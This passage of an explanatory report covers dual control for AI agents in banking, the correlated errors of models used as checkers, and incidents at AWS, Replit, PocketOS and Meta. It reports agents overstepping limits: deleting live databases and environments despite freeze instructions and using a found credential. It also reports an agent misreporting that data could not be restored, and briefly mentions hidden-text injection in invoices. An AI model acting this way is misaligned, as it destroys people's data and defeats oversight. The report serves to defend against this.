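The bank must also avoid accidentally letting the agent act as a checker. If an employee has lent the agent her login, as NIST reports people commonly do, the agent may be able to approve its own proposal in her name. Approval should require something the agent can't reach, such as a physical security key that the employee has to touch.

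If both approvers use an AI assistant to summarise the request, they may be reading the same model's account of the case, even though they have different logins, devices and managers. If the model's summary of the hotel's statement is wrong, both approvers will be misled, so at least one of them should read the statement itself.

### A model as the second checker

To avoid paying a second employee, a bank might have a different company's model check the refund and count its answer as the second approval. A model doesn't get tired and can read every document in seconds, but different models often make the same mistakes.

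Gorbett and colleagues had 15 openly available models judge the same true and false claims. After an adjustment for some models' tendency to answer yes, two models both accepted 13.3% of the false claims on average. Pairing models from different developers helped very little. In tests that read the models' internal activity, such pairing lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the activity, that share rose slightly. Lower correlation has a limited effect because the joint error also depends on each model's individual error rate.

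Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven developers on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes, where *k* is the number of judges:

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) · *r*)

By this calculation, nine judges are equivalent to 2.18 independent votes and two judges to 1.44, so the second model adds less than half a vote. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges with the same error rates would almost never all be wrong together. The most strongly correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different companies.

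Kohli estimates that panels of people are about twice as independent as the models. That estimate treats the people as interchangeable and assumes they answered separately, as a bank would want its second approver to do, so it doesn't describe two colleagues who discuss a case. The error rates also don't carry over to refunds, because people often disagree on the questions used, and the "right" answer was the majority view of 100 people.

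According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), more accurate models have more correlated errors. In one data set, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though the two have no publicly known connection. Stronger models can still be better checkers, because they also make fewer errors. If better models cut *p* from 20% to 5% while *r* rose from 0.25 to 0.6, the share of faults that both miss would fall from 8% to about 3%. But because the errors are correlated, a bank that multiplies the two models' error rates together will underestimate that share.

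A second model may be more useful for raising objections than for voting. In a test on legal questions, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, but at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. A majority vote overrules a model that is alone in being right, whereas under dual control a single objection can stop an action. Dual control would also block many legitimate refunds, because some model would object to them.

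There is less evidence on how a model's errors overlap with a person's. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers caught only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode missed. They would have caught about 16 if their errors had been independent of the model's, so the commands the model missed were apparently harder for people as well. But these testers approved nearly everything, so we can't infer much from their results about how a specialist consulting the ledger would perform.

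Hidden text in a hotel's invoice that misleads the agent can also mislead a second model that reads the invoice, but two employees who phone the hotel are much less exposed to it.

A model should be able to object to a request but not approve it. It can examine the refund before the two employees do, and either stop the request or flag what they should look at. If it finds no problem, the same number of people should still have to approve. For biometric matches, the AI Act requires two "natural persons", so a model can't replace either of them.

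### Stolen accounts and deceived approvers

The medication studies and the Citibank cases concern honest mistakes. They hardly test another purpose of dual control, for which the argument is stronger.

Suppose a criminal steals one approver's password or convincingly imitates his manager's voice on the phone. That is enough to get the $12,000 released under single approval, but under dual control the criminal also has to get past a second person, whose account is secure and who hasn't received the call. Roberts argues that scammers succeed by isolating a person and creating urgency, which is much harder to do to two people, and that two sets of credentials are harder to steal than one. The article is an opinion piece without measurements, but its reasoning is sound as long as the two approvers are independent of each other. An attacker who compromises the bank's login system may gain control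 of both accounts.

The same reasoning applies to an employee who steals. A corrupt approver has to recruit another, and each person approached might report the attempt. Even a second approver who reads only some requests closely deters theft, because the thief can't predict which ones. The deterrent disappears if everyone knows she approves everything.

### Delay and emergencies

Finding a second approver takes time, and so does the check itself. In the Sydney hospital, each check took the second nurse an average of 6.4 minutes, not counting the time spent looking for her, or about 133 hours of nursing time a day across the hospital. A bank that required two people to approve every refund above $500 would use its reviewers' time on cases where a second opinion rarely matters, and would probably get cursory approvals like those the Sydney observers saw. A high threshold keeps second approvals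 rare enough for reviewers to give each request proper attention.

A doctor who needs an agent to retrieve a patient's restricted record at three in the morning can't always wait for a colleague to approve the request. Hospitals and other organisations therefore often allow an emergency override, sometimes called "break glass", in which one authorised person acts alone.

Anyone who wants to avoid the second approval is also likely to try the override, so it should cover one action, expire quickly and require a stated reason. The software should alert other staff at once, and somebody who wasn't involved should review the case soon afterwards. The agent must never be able to invoke the override, even when it reports an emergency. If staff use it every week, the bank has set its threshold too low or has too few approvers on duty.

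One person should be able to stop an agent's action, but restarting it should require two people's approval. An employee who notices the agent issuing the same refund again and again should be able to halt it without waiting for a colleague to agree.

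## Incidents in which agents did damage

AWS employees normally need a second person's approval before they change a live system. In December 2025, an engineer let Kiro, Amazon's AI programming agent, make changes without that approval, and an AWS service went down. Amazon blamed the engineer's access settings, while press reports emphasised the agent's decision. Companies and their critics have had similar arguments about other cases in which agents did damage in real use.

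### An outage at AWS

In the Financial Times's February 2026 report on the outage, *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, employees said that AWS treated its AI tools as extensions of their operators and gave them the operators' permissions. A source in that report, quoted by TechTarget, said Kiro decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment". The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* also reports that the resulting outage lasted 13 hours.

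Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls". The company said the outage affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, in one of AWS's 39 regions, and that no customer had asked about it. Amazon also told the Financial Times that Kiro requests authorisation by default before it acts, but this engineer had "broader permissions than expected". It is unclear whether the engineer approved the deletion or Kiro never requested authorisation.

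Amazon argues that any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same outage with the same access. This is true, but an engineer with that access might never have chosen to delete a live environment. The permissions and the agent's decision could both have contributed to the outage, and the permissions are the part that a firm can fix quickly.

After the outage, Amazon introduced several safeguards, including "mandatory peer review for production access". This could mean that a colleague reviews each change, or only that a colleague reviews who gets access. The second would not stop an agent that already had access from making a bad change.

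The Financial Times also reported a second outage. Amazon told the newspaper that this outage had not affected a "customer facing AWS service", and later called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Both of Amazon's statements could be true if the second problem occurred in an internal system.

An agent can also contribute to an outage by giving bad advice that a person acts on. In March 2026 Amazon's shopping website had several serious outages in one week, including one that blocked checkout, prices and account access for six hours. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* reports that internal documents described a "trend of incidents" involving changes made with AI assistance. Amazon said that only one incident involved AI tools, and that in that case an engineer had acted on inaccurate advice rather than installing faulty AI-written code. If so, a policy engine that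 checked the AI tool's requests would have had nothing to block.

Fortune (2026) reported that an Amazon senior vice president planned to have more senior engineers approve AI-assisted changes. In The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*, Amazon says it is inaccurate to suggest that junior and mid-level engineers now need senior approval for every AI-assisted change.

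### Two deleted databases

Replit sells an agent that builds software from plain-language requests. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was testing it on a project with a live database. Fortune (2025) reports that the project was under a "code and action freeze" and that the agent had explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval. The agent still deleted the live data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

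The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data by rolling the database back to an earlier state. This was wrong, and Lemkin recovered the data himself.

The freeze evidently existed only as an instruction to the model. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said the company was working on a mode in which the agent can plan and chat but not change anything. Thom's *Building Production-ready Apps with Automated Database Migrations on Replit* explains that Replit also initially used one database for both development and live operation, so an agent experimenting with a new version of an app could damage the records of the app's real users.

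Replit separated the two databases, at first in a test release, according to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*. Masad also announced better rollback and, SFist (2025) reports, offered Lemkin a refund. Lemkin called the changes important steps but thought such tools were not yet ready for many commercial uses.

Replit's documentation now states that the agent can't modify the live database. But when a user publishes a new version of an app, Replit applies any changes the agent made to the development database's structure to the live database as well, which can include deleting a table or column. Publishing has therefore become the approval step, and it protects the live data only if the user checks what will change.

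The second deletion happened on 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software that car-rental firms use to manage bookings and payments. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to a post on X by PocketOS's founder (Crane, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*), the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a problem with a credential. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.

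An AI agent deleted the volume that held PocketOS's production database, using an access token it had found in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but the token also allowed its holder to delete live data. The deletion took a single call lasting nine seconds, and the backups appeared to be gone too.

PocketOS fell back on a three-month-old copy. The next morning, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect their cars, and the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the data, as Crane confirmed in a 27 April post quoted by Tom's Hardware.

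Crane blames both suppliers. Cursor advertised protection against destructive actions, and its instructions to the model prohibited them unless the user asked for them. Railway accepted the deletion without confirmation. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab gives Railway's side and accepts some of this criticism. A customer who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but the same deletion through the API, which the agent used, took effect at once.

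Crane and Abdelwahab disagree on whether PocketOS could have created a token with less access. Crane writes that every Railway token had full access. Abdelwahab replies that customers could already limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, but admits that the setup process did not make this choice obvious and that the easiest path gave too much access. A token limited to the staging environment might well have prevented the deletion. But the limits Abdelwahab lists restrict where a token works, and PocketOS wanted a token that could only manage domains, so Crane's demand for limits on each kind of operation is still reasonable.

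Railway now delays every deletion by 48 hours, however it is requested, and delays deleting the backups too. The delay protects customers from deletions by agents, whatever led to them, and from their own mistakes. It works for data because a host can keep a copy. A bank could get some of the same benefit by holding an unusual refund for a day before sending the money, though legitimate customers would also have to wait.

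Both agents apologetically explained their actions when their users questioned them. Replit's agent wrote that it had "panicked", and the Cursor agent listed the rules it had broken, which Crane calls a confession. These explanations are weak evidence of what caused the incidents, and Replit's agent had just been wrong about the rollback. The evidence is better in PocketOS's case, because both Crane and Railway published the command that the agent ran.

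The explanations do at least repeat the agents' instructions, which in both cases prohibited what the agent did. Crane concludes that system prompts are "advisory, not enforcing", which matches the test results on rules in prompts.

### Account takeovers through Meta's support tool

At Meta, outsiders used an AI-assisted support tool to take over other people's Instagram accounts, whereas no outsider was involved in the two deletions. The tool helped locked-out users and could have a password-reset link emailed. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, explains that the system did not properly check whether the email address a person gave belonged to the account, so it sent some reset links to people who did not own the accounts. Those people could then log in unless the owner had turned on two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of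 identity.

The misuse began on 17 April 2026 and Meta discovered it on 31 May, according to a breach notice published by the Maine Attorney General (2026). The notice lists 20,225 affected people. Europa Press' *La brecha de seguridad en la IA de soporte de Meta afecta* (2026) gives a total of 34,000 accounts, based on internal documents that The New York Times obtained. In about 20,000 of these, the attackers had access to personal data. The smaller total may therefore cover only accounts that someone probably entered.

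The attackers also changed the usernames of 3,500 accounts, which let anyone register the original names. Short, well-known names can sell for a lot of money. Meta can't simply return a name that another account now uses, so this damage is harder to reverse than a changed password.

Meta says that the tool "worked properly" and that a bug in separate code was at fault. If that is right, a more capable or better-trained model would not have helped. The system needed ordinary code to compare the address with the account's records before sending anything. The refund agent would have the same weakness if the bank let it pay refunds into any account number a customer typed.

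Meta turned the tool off on the day of the discovery, cancelled the outstanding reset links and required the owners of affected accounts to prove their identity. It promised to fix the check before relaunching the tool and to review similar recovery procedures on its other platforms. Europa Press reports that Meta kept its other AI products running. A spokesperson defended them by saying that 30% more users in the United States and Canada had recovered hacked accounts the year before with the new AI-supported programmes. Permanently shutting down such a tool would leave some of those users locked out.

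### Customers' agents in bank accounts

The most prominent case in a regulated industry involves customers' personal agents, which the banks did not deploy. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* (2026) reports that in October 2026 banks detected these agents at work inside customers' accounts. The news site Axios had described the problem on 22 October. According to EconoTimes' *Axios Reports AI Agents Reached U.S. Bank Accounts, Sometimes Beyond Instructions* (2026), the customers had generally given the agents access and their login details, but some agents appeared to go beyond what their users had asked for.

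The evidence that AI agents accessed US bank accounts without authorisation is thinner than the evidence for the other incidents. *Unauthorized AI agents are reportedly already accessing US bank accounts* (Bonk, 2026) attributes the claim to sources at several banks. Banks have trouble telling which actions a customer authorised, so some of this access may have been legitimate. Tom's Hardware's *US banks scramble to restrict AI agent activity* reports that some agents attempted transactions that breached policy. These attempts show that customers were at risk, but not that anyone lost money.

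The main weakness was that agents logged in with customers' own passwords. Several major US banks restricted outside agents, and in November major banks also warned customers that they could be financially responsible for their agents' mistakes (Michelle, 2026, *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes*). The warning may discourage customers from sharing their passwords, but it affects who pays for a mistaken transfer and does not prevent one.

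### The incidents compared by safeguard

The table compares the four incidents for which a company involved has published its own account of the cause.

| Incident | Automatic check on the action | Permissions | Human approval | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | none enforced the freeze | the agent could change live data | required by an instruction that the agent ignored | the user restored the data |
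| AWS, December 2025 | none described | broader than AWS expected | no second person approved, according to employees | service returned after a reported 13 hours |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | none, and deletion took effect at once | the token covered the whole account | required by an instruction that the agent ignored | the host recovered the data within days |
| Meta, April–May 2026 | the check on email addresses failed | the tool could trigger resets for accounts the requester did not own | none described | Meta secured the accounts, but lost usernames are hard to get back |

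Excessive permissions contributed to the damage in all four cases. With narrower permissions, Replit's agent could not have reached the live data, and PocketOS's agent would have needed a different credential. Permissions and checks are harder to separate at Meta, because the tool had to be able to reset the password of any locked-out user, and the system could limit it only by verifying each requester.

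In the two database deletions, the agent was supposed to ask for approval and did not, so nobody saw a request. In the experiments on approval fatigue, by contrast, people saw a dangerous request and accepted it. AWS is the only one of the four incidents where a two-person rule might have applied, and the engineer reportedly went ahead without the second person. These cases therefore provide no evidence about how well a second approver would have judged the request.

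Redaction would not have prevented any of the four incidents. In the Meta case, the intruders could read the personal data at risk by logging in to the accounts that held it, without getting it from the model.

The published accounts of the three software incidents do not mention prompt injection either. The agents at Replit, AWS and PocketOS chose destructive actions while working for legitimate users. Outsiders did abuse the tool at Meta, but Meta attributes their success to the missing check. Most defences tested on AgentDojo and similar benchmarks are for attacks through hidden text, so good results there would not show that a firm is protected from an agent's own bad judgement. However, attacks may be less visible than agents' mistakes, since a victim might not notice an attack or might prefer not to publicise it.

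The companies mostly responded with controls in ordinary software and procedures, which do not depend on the model following its instructions more reliably. Replit separated its databases, Railway delayed deletions, Meta promised a working address check, and Amazon required peer review.

### Gaps in the incident record

These cases became public because Lemkin and Crane posted about their losses on social media, AWS employees spoke to a newspaper, and state laws required Meta to notify the authorities. If a bank's refund agent overpaid a few hundred customers, the public might never find out, because the customers would have little reason to complain and the bank could correct the error privately.

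Software firms are probably overrepresented among the public cases. Their engineers adopted agents early, gave them broad access and tend to discuss failures in public. Banks and hospitals have stronger reasons not to disclose failures, including confidentiality duties and the risk of alarming customers or patients. The small number of public cases from these sectors is weak evidence that their agents are safer.

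Cases in which a safeguard worked are even less visible. If a policy engine had refused the PocketOS deletion, the only record would have been a log entry, and Crane would have had no reason to write about it. Readers can learn from incident reports which safeguards were missing or failed, but not how often the same safeguards work elsewhere.

Public databases make the known cases easier to find, but they rely heavily on news coverage. The AI Incident Database's entry for PocketOS has three reports and describes the companies' roles as alleged. Software assigned some of its risk categories. The database's page for SaaStr (AI Incident Database's *SaaStr*) lists the Replit deletion with five reports. A count of such entries measures how many incidents journalists and editors noticed, which may change even if the number of incidents does not.

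The OECD runs a monitor that automatically collects and classifies incidents from the news. Its entry on Kiro, *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026), has an AI-written summary that states as fact that AWS had at least two outages and that Kiro made "unauthorized changes". Amazon denies that a second event affected AWS and attributes the first to overly broad access settings. The summary mentions that Amazon blamed user error, but not that the number of outages is in dispute. The OECD warns that the monitor's contents do not represent its official views.

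Legal notices are more precise. The Maine Attorney General's notice gives the dates when the Meta breach began and when Meta discovered it, and the total number of people affected, including 30 in Maine. But it classifies the breach only as "Other", and the clearest sign that AI was involved is the file name of an attached letter. A researcher searching such notices by category would miss the incidents that involved agents.

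Breach laws also cover only some kinds of harm, mainly unauthorized access to personal data. An agent that deletes a database, sends a payment twice or enters the wrong allergy in a patient's record may do serious damage without exposing any data to an outsider. In the EU, the Digital Operational Resilience Act requires financial firms to report major technology incidents to their supervisors, whatever software caused them. But supervisors do not generally publish the individual reports, and many smaller errors by agents would not count as major.

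Even a complete list of incidents would not give a failure rate, because nobody publishes the number of actions that agents take. Ten serious incidents in 10,000 consequential actions would be an alarming rate of one in 1,000, but in ten billion actions the rate would be one in a billion. Amazon's argument that a person could have caused the same outage has the same problem, because testing whether agents are more dangerous than engineers would require the error rates of both for similar work.

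A single firm can use its own records to better estimate how often its agent makes harmful mistakes. If the bank records which refunds it later had to reverse, it can calculate their share of all the refunds in its decision log and ledger, then compare this rate with that of employees who handle similar refunds.
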